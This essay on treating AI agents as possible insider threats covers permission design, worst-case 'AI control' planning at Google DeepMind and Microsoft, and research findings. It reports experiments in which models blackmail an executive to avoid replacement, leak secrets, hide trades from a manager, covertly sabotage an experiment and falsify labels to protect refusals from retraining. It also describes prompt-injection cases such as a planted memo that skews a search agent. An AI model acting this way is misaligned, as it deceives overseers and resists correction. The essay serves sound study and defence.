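John "Four" Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy, argues that permissions fixed by role or by process may work badly for agents (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*). As a company automates more of its work, he says, it becomes harder to tell which employee an agent is working for. One agent may do tasks that belong to several roles, and the company may want to use the same capable agent in many processes.

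Suppose the accounts agent registers suppliers, pays bills and chases late deliveries. If the company gives it the permissions of every role it fills, it has more authority than any one clerk, and the separation of duties between clerks disappears.

Flynn proposes permissions that change in real time with the task. An agent might have access to a database for one task and lose it minutes later when it starts work in another process. He would pair this with monitoring that compares the agent's behaviour with what is normal for each task and cuts off access when the two differ. The proposal is part of a wider DeepMind plan to treat its own agents as possible rogue insiders. Flynn told Kahn that a lot of the work on access control and detection is already in production, but he gave no figures on how well it performs.

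To limit excessive agency, OWASP recommends that a tool act with the permissions of the user who made the request, and with only the minimum needed. The restriction to the minimum matters because an employee's full access is usually far more than one request requires. Using the requester's permissions works less well for an overnight payment run that no particular employee requested.

A permission for a single task resembles an object capability, because the authority comes with the request. The finance system could give the accounts agent a credential that expires after ten minutes and is valid for one payment, with the account and amount taken from an approved purchase order. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists short-lived credentials and a policy check before each tool call among the controls in OWASP's agentic guidance. In the invented example, the agent could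 then send only the money for that day's approved bills, about $10,000 on average, and only to the suppliers owed it.

Limiting an agent's permissions to those its task requires works only if the task is described accurately. The agent must not supply that description, because if it can obtain payment credentials by stating that it is paying a bill, it can obtain them at any time. The software that assigns the work should describe the task instead.

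Switching permissions between tasks also doesn't restore separation of duties. An agent that can't make payments while it registers suppliers could add a false supplier in the morning and pay it in the afternoon, with the right permission each time. The company would need a rule that spans both tasks, such as one that bars an agent from paying any supplier it registered.

Snyk recommends a machine-readable "manifest" that declares which inputs an agent should use, which tools it should call and what it should produce. Software can then reject an action outside that scope even when the agent's permissions allow it. Snyk acknowledges that this is an emerging practice and that most teams have never written such a specification for any system. A company could reasonably start with payments, where the task is narrow and the accounts, amounts and orders are already on record.

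### Bad work inside the permitted scope

A patient agent can do considerable harm without approaching any limit. If the accounts agent diverts one average payment of $500 a day, it stays far below the daily total of $15,000. Over 250 working days the company loses $125,000, or 50 times what it would lose to honest mistakes. A rule that allows payments only to registered suppliers would limit the agent to favouring one of them, but it wouldn't stop the agent from repeatedly ordering poor goods.

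Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. Under ASI02, "tool misuse and exploitation", Sotiropoulos describes an agent with one tool that deletes old records and another that sends email. An attacker's request leads the agent to treat valid records as old, delete them and send the affected data outside the company, though each call is within policy. Dropping the agent's privileges once it has read an outsider's text could block this sequence, but not if the agent chose it without outside prompting.

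Snyk presents a longer fictional case, in which an agent called Indexer maintains a company's internal search engine. Indexer reads a planted memo, written like ordinary product guidance, suggesting that rarely opened documents matter less. It starts following links into files outside its approved collections, and later ranks security advisories and audit notes so low that nobody finds them. A compliance review then misses a known vulnerability. Investigators find no malicious code or policy violation.

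Indexer could read the whole document store, although its job required only the approved collections. This was an excessive permission by OWASP's definition, and removing it would have stopped Indexer's early wandering outside them. Snyk's argument from the case, that rogue agents don't need expanded permissions to cause harm, is therefore only partly true of Indexer. Harmful ranking is harder to prevent because Indexer has to score documents. Snyk concedes that a manifest can't easily specify which scoring patterns are acceptable, since harmful scoring has the same form as useful scoring.

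Snyk's remedy is to examine the results. The company can regularly search for documents it knows are important, track whether whole categories are disappearing from the results, and have a person inspect a sample of low-ranked documents. Like a comparison of payments with delivery records, these checks catch both mistaken and hostile agents, as long as the agent can't influence which cases the company samples.

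OWASP's remedy for excessive autonomy is human approval, which helps little if the approver relies on a misleading account from the agent. Palo Alto Networks adds that such cases are hard to investigate because the human took the last recorded action.

Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, told Kahn that an agent could sabotage work through persuasion, by presenting flawed results and hiding the flaws so that its users reach the wrong conclusions. The users would then act on those conclusions with their own permissions, which limits on the agent don't restrict.

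## The case for planning as though the model were hostile

The accounts company needed some idea of how likely its agent was to be hostile to decide how tightly to cap the agent's payments, but nobody can give it a reliable figure. Researchers in AI control, who study how to keep AI systems safe to use even if the systems work against their overseers, instead suppose that the model is hostile and ask whether the safeguards around it would hold.

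A developer can ask what a hostile model could do without believing that its own model is scheming. Bank auditors check whether a dishonest cashier could empty the till, even at branches where every cashier is honest, because they are testing the branch's procedures. Likewise, if a developer finds that a hostile model could copy its own weights off the company's network, the developer has learned something about the network but nothing about the model's goals.

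### From unverified goals to worst-case planning

The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can yet verify what goals a model has.
2. A hostile model could do far more harm than a careless one with the same access.
3. Safeguards that hold against a hostile model should also cover milder failures.

If all three are true, a developer should design its safeguards against the hostile model, even if it thinks carelessness much more likely.

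Clean test results can't establish a model's goals if the model may recognise the tests. Examining how the developer built the model doesn't settle the matter either. In the October essay that Financial Express quotes, Nadella says engineers can trace ordinary software's behaviour to a specific path through the code, but can't trace a model's output to particular training data or weights. The probability that a model is hostile is therefore uncertain, though not necessarily high. A developer with no safeguards against a hostile model is in effect assuming, without grounds, that the probability is zero.

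A hostile agent can do more harm than a careless one because it can choose the most damaging action and the best moment for it. In the invented accounts case, this choice made a day's losses 10,000 times larger. Security Boulevard's *Google DeepMind Treats Advanced AI as ‘Insider Threats’ in New Cybersecurity Roadmap* (2026) lists harms an agent could do inside an AI company, such as setting up a hidden, unmonitored deployment or subtly altering research results. An agent is unlikely to set up a hidden deployment by accident. It may well get research results wrong by accident, but a hostile agent could choose errors that all favour its aim and put them where reviewers seldom look. The gap between hostile and careless harm can be much smaller where software repeats one mistake thousands of times, as at Knight Capital.

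For outright limits on what an agent can do, the premise about milder failures is a matter of simple mathematics. Let $A$ be the set of actions open to the agent and $\ell(a)$ the loss from action $a$. However the agent chooses its actions,

$$E[\ell(a)] \le \max_{a \in A} \ell(a).$$

A hostile agent tries to cause the maximum loss, on the right-hand side, while a careless one usually causes much less. If the company shrinks $A$ until that maximum is tolerable, it limits its losses from both, and from an agent that a fraudster has hijacked. The inequality does not guarantee this for safeguards that detect or discourage misconduct.

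### When precautions pay for themselves

Suppose precautions cost $C$ and remove a fraction $r$ of the loss $L$ that a hostile model would cause. If the probability of hostility is $p$, the expected saving is $prL$, so the precautions pay off when

$$prL > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{rL}.$$

In an invented case, a developer can spend \$2 million on precautions that would halve a loss of \$1 billion. The threshold is

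$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.004 = 0.4\%.$$

At that probability, the odds are 249 to 1 against the model being hostile, and the precautions still break even. So a developer can spend heavily on guarding against the worst case while expecting it not to happen. The break-even probability varies a great deal with the inputs, though.

| Change to the case | Threshold |
|---|---|
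| None | 0.4% |
| The precautions remove 5% of the loss, not half | 4% |
| Delays to honest work raise the cost to $20 million | 4% |
| The loss is $1 trillion | 0.0004% |

It is hard to measure what fraction of the loss the precautions would remove. A developer can estimate it by having its staff, or another model, play the hostile model in a drill. If a real hostile model would plan better than the stand-in, the precautions would remove less of the loss than the developer estimated.

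Critics of worst-case planning have a point that precautions also prevent some useful work. An agent that has to wait for permission is worth less to the company that pays for it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, accepts that developers will have to give up some capability to keep people in control, which he calls "a very tough tradeoff" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

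The usual reply is that precautions can vary with the stakes. Google DeepMind's plan for its own agents allows staff to review low-risk, reversible actions after the fact, and reserves blocking in advance for dangers such as major cyberattacks. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) describes precautions that also increase over time. A company starts by evaluating what its agents do, then adds monitoring and alerts, and builds the means to cut off an agent in real time only when models are capable enough to need it. This answers the objection when an agent is tidying a directory that has a backup, but less well when it is paying bills, because the company may never recover a payment once the bank has sent it.

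The trillion-dollar row shows a weakness in the rule. The threshold in that row is a probability of one in 250,000, which nobody can distinguish from one in ten million. If planners can assume as large a loss as they like, the rule will justify almost any expense, and the decision will depend on a guess about the loss.

The rule also leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Opportunity.** A hostile model may never get the chance to do the damage. If there is a 1% chance that the model is hostile and a one-in-ten chance that a hostile model would cause the loss, the probability to compare with the threshold is 0.1%.
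- **Other benefits.** If the same precautions also prevent $1.5 million of ordinary mistakes, their net cost is $500,000 and the threshold drops to 0.1%.
- **Who bears the loss.** If $900 million of the billion would fall on outsiders, a developer that counts only its own $100 million gets a threshold of 4%. The public would want precautions that the developer has no financial reason to buy.
- **Ruin.** The rule treats a 0.4% chance of losing $1 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $4 million. A company that the larger loss would bankrupt could reasonably pay more than that to avoid it.

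Finally, the rule compares precautions only with doing nothing, but the developer could spend the money on something else. Suppose the same $2 million could buy defences against prompt injection that would halve a 10% chance of losing $50 million. Those defences would save $2.5 million on average. Precautions against a hostile model would save that much only if the probability of hostility were at least 0.5%. If it were 0.45%, both would be worth buying, but a developer that could afford only one should buy the defences against injection.

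### Google DeepMind's hypothetical adversary

Google DeepMind publicly adopted this assumption on 18 June 2026 in the *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, a plan for AI agents working inside Google. Its researchers call their approach "conservative, worst-case" and assume a "hypothetical AI adversary" that pursues undesirable goals within the company. In the accompanying post, *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) compare such an agent to a rogue employee who already has access to the office.

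Comparing the model to a hostile insider gives security staff specific techniques to prepare for. DeepMind's researchers started from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' tactics and techniques, and drew up a corresponding list for a hostile agent. Staff can look for each technique separately and run drills against it. For example, they can rehearse their response to an attempt to start an unauthorised copy of a model, whereas a general warning that the model might turn on them is too vague to rehearse.

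Rohin Shah favours planning this way because alignment, which he regards as the first line of defence, might fail. He told Kahn that the question is then how to mitigate the harm. Security teams already deal with employees who might be malicious, he says, so AI developers can borrow their methods. He cautions that AI is "systematically different from humans". That fits the mixed record of insider-threat methods applied to models. Testing works better on models than on people, but deterrence may not work at all.

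Shah and Flynn also compare their approach to a driving instructor with dual controls, who trusts the student but can brake if the student makes a mistake. The analogy suits a careless agent better than the adversary in the roadmap, which may wait to misbehave until no one is watching.

DeepMind treats the adversary as hypothetical, which is its answer to the objection that such planning ascribes intent to a model without evidence. The Miami Herald's *Google DeepMind prepares for risk of AI agents going rogue* notes that the planning is precautionary and that no security incident at DeepMind prompted it. Shah and Flynn report that most of the events their monitoring flagged in a million coding tasks did not come from adversarial intent. Experiments in which models resort to blackmail are relevant to how likely hostility is, which the roadmap's assumption leaves open.

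The answer is good as long as the assumption is used only to design safeguards. The assumption would be a poor starting point for an investigation. Someone who assumed that the hurried accounts agent was hostile might search for a hidden scheme, even though the agent had written in the ledger that it skipped the phone call to meet a deadline.

### Microsoft's compromised insider

Microsoft's leaders took up similar language in October 2026. "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start," Nadella wrote in an essay on 10 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake*, which describes the essay as his personal view, not company policy. Clubic's *Pour le patron de Microsoft, l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite* observes that he sets alignment aside and treats the matter as an engineering problem of surrounding an unpredictable model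 with predictable systems, human controls and reliable procedures.

Nine days later the company's security business adopted the idea. Gallot published a post called "Securing the agentic insider", and The Tribune's *AI agents can pose insider security risks even without being hacked* quotes her warning that agents will collude with one another to reach their objectives "without needing to be compromised". Business Today's *'AI models cannot be trusted'* reports that she also wrote that frontier models "cannot be trusted", but denied that they are inherently malicious. In a companion post, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, Nadim Abdo (2026), Microsoft's vice president for identity and network access, presents new products for containing agents. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* quotes his statement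 that "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority."

A year earlier, Microsoft had mainly been worried about outsiders. Its *Beware of double agents* (2025) warned that agents have trouble telling safe operations from new instructions that an attacker has slipped in. Gallot's remark goes further, because it concerns agents that nobody has compromised. But Microsoft's announcement illustrates the danger with a confused deputy. In its example, relayed by Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026), an expenses agent reads hostile instructions in an outside document and tries to do something unrelated to expenses.

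Microsoft's insider is therefore a broader category than DeepMind's adversary, because it includes agents that make mistakes and agents that an outsider has taken over. Many of the same limits suit both, since a model under an attacker's control can do as much damage as one with its own aims. But "compromised" usually implies an attacker, and a company that thinks in those terms may expect the danger to end when it shuts the attacker out.

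Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* (2026) reports a TechCrunch writer's complaint that Microsoft's stance is self-serving, because the company invests in OpenAI and Anthropic, builds its own models, and wants customers to buy its security tools instead of the AI labs'. That is a reason to check the claims about the products, but it doesn't weaken the case for having someone other than the model's supplier control the model's permissions.

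A better criticism concerns the AI agents Microsoft sells to supervise other AI agents. Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security* asks who will supervise the supervisors. Nadella had already warned against "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model monitors another, according to Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags ‘black box’ AI risks*. Microsoft replies that people set the policies and keep the important decisions. That limits the supervising agents' authority but doesn't make their judgement easier to inspect.

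### Where a careless agent fails and a hostile one would not

A safeguard can work against a hostile agent by deterring it. Suppose the accounts company detects 90% of improper payments within a day and shuts down any agent that makes one. A hostile agent that needs to keep its position might make no improper payments, and a planner who had considered only hostile agents would count the safeguard as a success. A careless agent doesn't weigh the risk, so the safeguard doesn't deter it. If 20 careless agents each make one improper payment, the company can expect to detect about 18 of them after the money has gone and miss the other two.

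A hostile agent may also have reasons to protect things that a careless one would destroy. An agent that diverts money needs the company to stay solvent and the payment system to keep running, while an agent told to free up disk space might delete the ledger. Backups would allow the company to restore it, but a planner who listed only what a thief would want could forget them. Similarly, a search for signs of concealment would miss an agent that caused damage through haste and hid nothing.

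Defenders of worst-case planning can reply that the worst case should include every action the agent could take, even pointless destruction, and not just those that would serve some imagined plot. This is right, and it means that a hard limit such as a payment cap, if it holds against a hostile model, also holds against a careless one. But safeguards that depend on what the agent is trying to achieve may stop a hostile model and still fail against a careless one, so a company has to test those against careless behaviour separately.

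In practice, the two kinds of failure overlap considerably. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* points out that agents just trying to finish an assigned task can improvise when something blocks them. Controls that would stop a hostile agent will stop these agents too. Shah and Flynn's research on monitoring coding agents began with a hypothetical adversary. They say it helped them build a live monitor for another agent, Gemini Spark, that lets staff respond to problems such as unintentional data deletion.

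Planning as though the model were hostile accounts less easily for outsiders who hijack it. Shah and Flynn propose giving agents permissions according to their verified behaviour, so that trust grows with controlled, incremental access. This makes sense if the danger lies in the agent's own dispositions. Six months of honest payments are some evidence of those dispositions, but little evidence of how the agent would respond to hidden text in the next invoice. If the company raises the agent's payment cap because of its record, a fraudster who hijacks the agent can use the higher cap.

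Some critics would say that talk of hostile models draws attention from prompt injection, which attackers are using now. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* gives figures from Microsoft's threat report, which covers the year to June 2026. Over 90 days, malicious links injected through the outputs of models and tools made up 52% of the attack activity that Microsoft observed against AI systems on its cloud. Attempts to bypass a model's safety training or rules made up another 16%. These are shares of attacks, so they would not include an agent that misbehaved without an attacker. The figures are good evidence that companies need defences against outsiders, but they don't help to rank those defences against precautions for a hostile model.

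In DeepMind's plan, Shah and Flynn include sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment) and resistance to prompt injection in the foundation of their security, then add precautions against misaligned agents on top. A large company can pay for every layer. A smaller one that bought the precautions against misaligned agents first, because the idea of a rogue AI had caught its directors' attention, would make the mistake the critics fear.

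### Treating models as suspects

Suspicion could also make models behave worse. Language models learn from published text, which now includes plans that describe them as adversaries, and a model might adopt that role. An agent told in its prompt that nobody trusts it might become more careful, or more evasive. These are conjectures, and Shah's caveat about the difference between AI and people applies to them. An employee may resent suspicion, but that is no reason to assume that a model will.

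A developer can avoid much of the problem by not telling the agent about most limits, since they work anyway. For example, a bank enforces a payment cap whether or not the agent's instructions mention it. If a notice seems useful, the developer can run the same tasks with and without it and compare how often the agent breaks a rule.

The effect on reviewers may matter more. If the company tells them to watch for hostile agents, and only one alarm in 1,000 involves one, they will see hundreds of innocent cases before a guilty one and may stop looking closely. The company could instead label each alarm with what the agent did, such as "paid a new account without a phone call". The reviewer then has a real fault to correct nearly every time, and doesn't have to decide first whether the agent meant it.

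## What experiments show about agents' motives

DeepMind's planners did not have to determine how likely a model is to act against its employer. Researchers have tried to find out by giving models the means and a reason to harm a fictional employer. The best-known attempt is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, which compares the models' behaviour to an insider threat.

### The Summit Bridge experiment

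The model plays Alex, an agent that oversees email at a fictional company, Summit Bridge. Alex can read all the company's mail and send messages without anyone's approval. It can learn from the emails that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair. In a second scenario, set at a military contractor, someone claiming to be from a rival firm asks by email for confidential blueprints.

The researchers applied two pressures. They created a conflict of goals by telling the model that its primary goal was to serve American interests, then including emails that showed the company was adopting a global outlook. They created a threat of replacement by including emails that said a new model would take over from Alex that day. They tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers, usually running each version 100 times per model. The table gives results for eight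 of the models.

| Model | Blackmail, both pressures | Blackmail, replacement only | Leak, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

Without either pressure, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was in one of Llama 4 Maverick's 100 runs. This is evidence that the leaks were not simply a case of a confused deputy. An outsider asked for the blueprints, and the models had no proof of his identity, but his request alone almost never led to a leak. The models leaked when the request also served a goal that the company had abandoned.

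Adding instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information helped only partly. With both pressures present, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate dropped from 96% to 37%, and its leak rate from 96% to 75%. By contrast, a sentence about scope stopped Claude Code's unrequested actions on harmless tasks. A rule in the prompt seems to protect much less when following it means failing at the goal.

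In another version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It wrote that it was in a test in 64.8% of 500 runs and that the situation was real in 21.4%. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the "real" runs and 6.5% of the "test" runs. The researchers didn't control which answer the model gave, so some other difference between the runs may have influenced both the answer and the blackmail. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that the model blackmailed Kyle because it knew nothing was at stake.

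These rates don't estimate how often an office agent would blackmail someone, because the researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave and removed the alternatives. For example, colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, and the board could not be reached. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

### A goal, a role or an error

The blackmail has at least three possible explanations. The model may have a stable goal, such as staying in operation, that it would also pursue in other settings. It may be playing a role, because an AI that finds a guilty secret minutes before its own shutdown resembles a character in a thriller. Or it may be making an incoherent error that doesn't consistently serve any aim. These explanations imply different results when researchers change the experiment.

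| Reading | Same stakes, different story | Same prompt, many runs | Reversed consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable goal | Conduct stays the same | Conduct is similar | Conduct reverses |
| Suggested role | Conduct changes with the story | Conduct is similar | Conduct reverses only if it suits the part |
| Incoherent error | No pattern | Conduct varies | No effect |

Random error is a poor explanation for a model that does the same thing in 96 runs out of 100. But the Summit Bridge results don't fit a single fixed goal well either, because Claude Opus 4 served whatever goal its instructions contained. The researchers gave it eight goals, in four opposing pairs, and it leaked documents for all of them, at rates from 2% to 84%. A model with one aim of its own would have little reason to leak for opposite causes.

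Since the deployer wrote those instructions, much of the goal-conflict result looks like an extreme form of overreach. The hurried accounts agent broke a rule to carry out the company's order. Alex was also carrying out a company order, but it did something far worse, and the company no longer supported the order.

That explanation doesn't account for the runs with only a threat of replacement. The model had no assigned goal, and according to the emails its successor had the same priorities, yet Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle 86% of the time. In their written reasoning, some models called self-preservation critical, some doubted the claim about the successor, and some concluded that because they had served the company well, their shutdown must be bad for it. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes.

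### The comparison with talking apes

A month after the blackmail study, twelve researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised this line of work in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The early reports were exciting, and one described a chimp that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

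Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming: it relies on anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, lacks a clear theory of what would count as evidence, and credits models with beliefs and desires. They argue that the blackmail scenario shows that models can behave harmfully but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived setting. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence offstage.

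Their most useful suggestion is to test the same kind of conflict without the menacing story. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better, and it wavers between them. Nobody would call that scheming, though many scheming experiments have a similar structure. The Summit Bridge controls, which removed the pressures, are good evidence that the pressures caused the blackmail. But no control put the same pressures into a dull story, and only that would show how much of the behaviour came from the drama.

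The actor comparison gives a company only limited reassurance, because an agent playing a blackmailer through a live email account sends real threats. Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model that can scheme but has no tendency to do so is less worrying, because a fully compliant model will do as it is told. Claude Opus 4, however, used the affair as leverage in 37% of runs after being told not to. The ban competed with the goal in its instructions, so the model may still have been trying to follow orders when it put the goal ahead of the ban.

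### The insider-trading experiment

The same dispute surrounds the stock-trading experiment that Martin and Mercer describe, in which a model traded on an inside tip and hid its reason from its manager. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, who ran it, pressured the model with an email saying the company was doing badly and needed a better quarter. In one run, before reporting to the manager, the model wrote that it couldn't admit to using inside information.

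Martin and Mercer explain this without attributing to the model any intention to deceive. On their account, management's disapproval had no bearing on how the model pursued its goal of making money. They add that statistical prediction applied to an ambiguous prompt can produce what looks like calculated deceit. In support, they cite a study in which models playing blackjack departed from fair play when the instruction to deal at random was only implicit, but largely played fair when given an explicit choice.

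The false report is harder to explain this way, because if the disapproval had no bearing on the model's conduct, the model had nothing to hide. A suggested role explains both the trade and the report better. Fiction and news reports often describe traders who act on a tip and then lie about it, and a model trained on them could continue the pattern without any lasting aim. The experimenters drew no conclusion about how common the behaviour would be. Summerfield and colleagues note that the experimenters tested a single scenario and called the result an existence proof.

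### Measuring consistent and inconsistent error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how far models' failures come from consistent pursuit of the wrong thing. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the model always errs in the same way, to 1, when its errors cancel out on average.

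Suppose three AI agents pay bills, and each payment should match the bill exactly. One always overpays by £10. Another overpays by £10 half the time and underpays by £10 the other half. A third overpays by £14 half the time and underpays by £2 the other half, so it overpays by £6 on average.

| Agent's payments | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always £10 over | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
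| £10 over or £10 under | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| £14 over or £2 under | 36 | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |

All three have the same average squared error, but only the first looks like an agent with a steady purpose.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. They generally took at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate, so the extra time that hard questions take doesn't fully explain the pattern.

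Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Averaging many attempts reduces the variance, but an agent usually can't take back a payment and try again.

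The conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the tasks tested, since exam questions and coding problems have right answers and the models had no evident incentive to give wrong ones. The paper acknowledges that if developers train models towards a badly specified objective, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. Incoherence is also a share of the error, so it doesn't measure how often a model fails.

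Applying the same arithmetic to the blackmail rates gives a different picture. Score a run as 1 if the model blackmails and 0 if it doesn't, with 0 as the right answer. If the model blackmails with probability $p$, the squared bias is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. These add up to $p$, so

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1 - p.$$

For Claude Opus 4 under both pressures, incoherence is 0.04. For Qwen3-235B, which blackmailed in 9% of runs, it is 0.91. Scattered error could explain the Qwen result but not the Claude result. A high score doesn't rule out planning, however, since an agent that diverted one payment in 1,000, at random, would score 0.999 even if it planned every diversion carefully. Consistency also can't show whether an agent is pursuing a goal or playing a role, because an agent can play a role consistently.

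### Why the blackmail rate fell

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 never resorted to blackmail on the test. A longer account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), explains how this happened.

Most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chat conversations without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues think that in a situation this training didn't cover, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in its original training text, including in science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research significantly more often in a test scenario when the AI character had a name other than Claude.

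They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. Its average misbehaviour rate across three scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. They then trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. This worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the tests, and led to better behaviour on a broader assessment. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

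These results favour the role reading. Training on stories unrelated to blackmail made blackmail less common, as one would expect if the model had been copying its behaviour from other stories. The results don't rule out that the model was pursuing a goal, since training can change goals too, and Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

The zero score for Opus 4.5 is also stronger evidence than the zeros for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Those two are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test, so their scores are weak evidence of how they behave in other situations. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

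### New scenarios for 2026 models

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for failures in newer models from six developers. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, and the agent's team overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Of the eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly, in one of 20 runs. Open defiance was more common; for example, Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 runs but told the team each time.

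In another scenario, a company founder asks an agent on his laptop to help hide from investors a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 altered the records in 13 of 20 runs, refused to help in some runs, and in others warned the investors against the founder's wishes. This mix of behaviour is hard to explain by one stable goal. But another AI model played the people in the scenario, and differences in what they said may have caused some of the variation.

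The clearest evidence of purpose comes from a routine labelling task. The model reads a transcript in which another model refuses an order on ethical grounds, and has to label whether that model followed its operator's instructions. The correct label is always "non-compliant". Lynch and colleagues varied only what they told the labelling model about how the labels would be used. When they said that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train the refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When they said that developers would train against "compliant" transcripts instead, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 85.6% and 16.7%.

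Random error wouldn't reverse when the consequences did, and the scenario had no affair or countdown that might have prompted the models to play a villain. Nobody had given them the goal of protecting refusals. The result looks like a preference about how AI models should behave, strong enough to make a model falsify a record.

The models acted on this preference less often when they had an honest alternative. When they could formally decline to label a transcript, Opus 4.8's error rate dropped to 16.7% and Mythos Preview's to 4.4%. The test also used transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the lower rates for other developers' models, such as 11.1% for GPT-5.5, don't show that those models are more reliable in general.

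*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* claims that the most dangerous human insiders are those who sincerely adopt a slightly wrong version of their organisation's goals. The mislabelling models resemble these insiders more than they resemble thieves. They would be a particular problem as supervisors of other models, because they might excuse conduct they approved of.

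### What each reading means for defence

An agent with a stable goal fits the untrusted-insider model, because it would keep that goal after the company blocked one way of reaching it. The mislabelling result supports this model for a narrow set of values, but it doesn't show the long-term planning that a full insider threat would involve.

If the agent is playing a role suggested by the text it reads, the confused-deputy model becomes more relevant, because whoever writes that text can influence the role. A fraudster could supply a story instead of an instruction. The company could also cause the problem without any attacker, by writing a melodramatic prompt or leaving emails in the inbox that suggest a harmful role. In that case, tracing the source of an instruction wouldn't help, but limiting the agent's authority would.

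Incoherent errors support neither the insider model nor the confused-deputy model. The appropriate precautions are those an engineer would take against accidents, such as payment caps, backups and independent checks. Investigators would mostly waste their time looking for a motive behind each failure.

The fall in Claude's blackmail rate is consistent with all of these readings. Training may have removed a goal, replaced a bad role with a better one or made the model less erratic. A model with a hidden goal might also have learned to recognise a famous test. Researchers checked for something like this in Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing its internal representations of being tested, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, according to Lynch and colleagues. That is far below Claude Opus 4's 96%, so most of the improvement seems real, but the 0% rate was partly due to the model recognising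 the test.

Changing the consequences of an agent's action reveals more about its motives than repeating a known scenario. The accounts company could give its agent the same doubtful invoice many times, varying only who would benefit from the payment. If the agent approved it mainly when the money would keep the agent running, that would be evidence of a motive. If the agent approved it equally often whoever benefited, carelessness would be more likely.

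## What incidents show about why agents cause harm

Investigators of a real incident have to infer the agent's reasons from what it did and wrote, because they can't rerun the incident and change only who benefits, as an experimenter can with an invoice. They can still ask the four questions asked about the £40,000 payment: whether an outsider instigated the act, whose goal it served, whether the agent recognised that it lacked permission, and whether it hid what it did.

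In 2026, several organisations published detailed accounts of agents that broke rules. Most of these agents were being trained or tested, often with some safeguards switched off, so the accounts are better evidence of why agents break rules than of how often they do so in ordinary work.

### Outsiders who misled an agent

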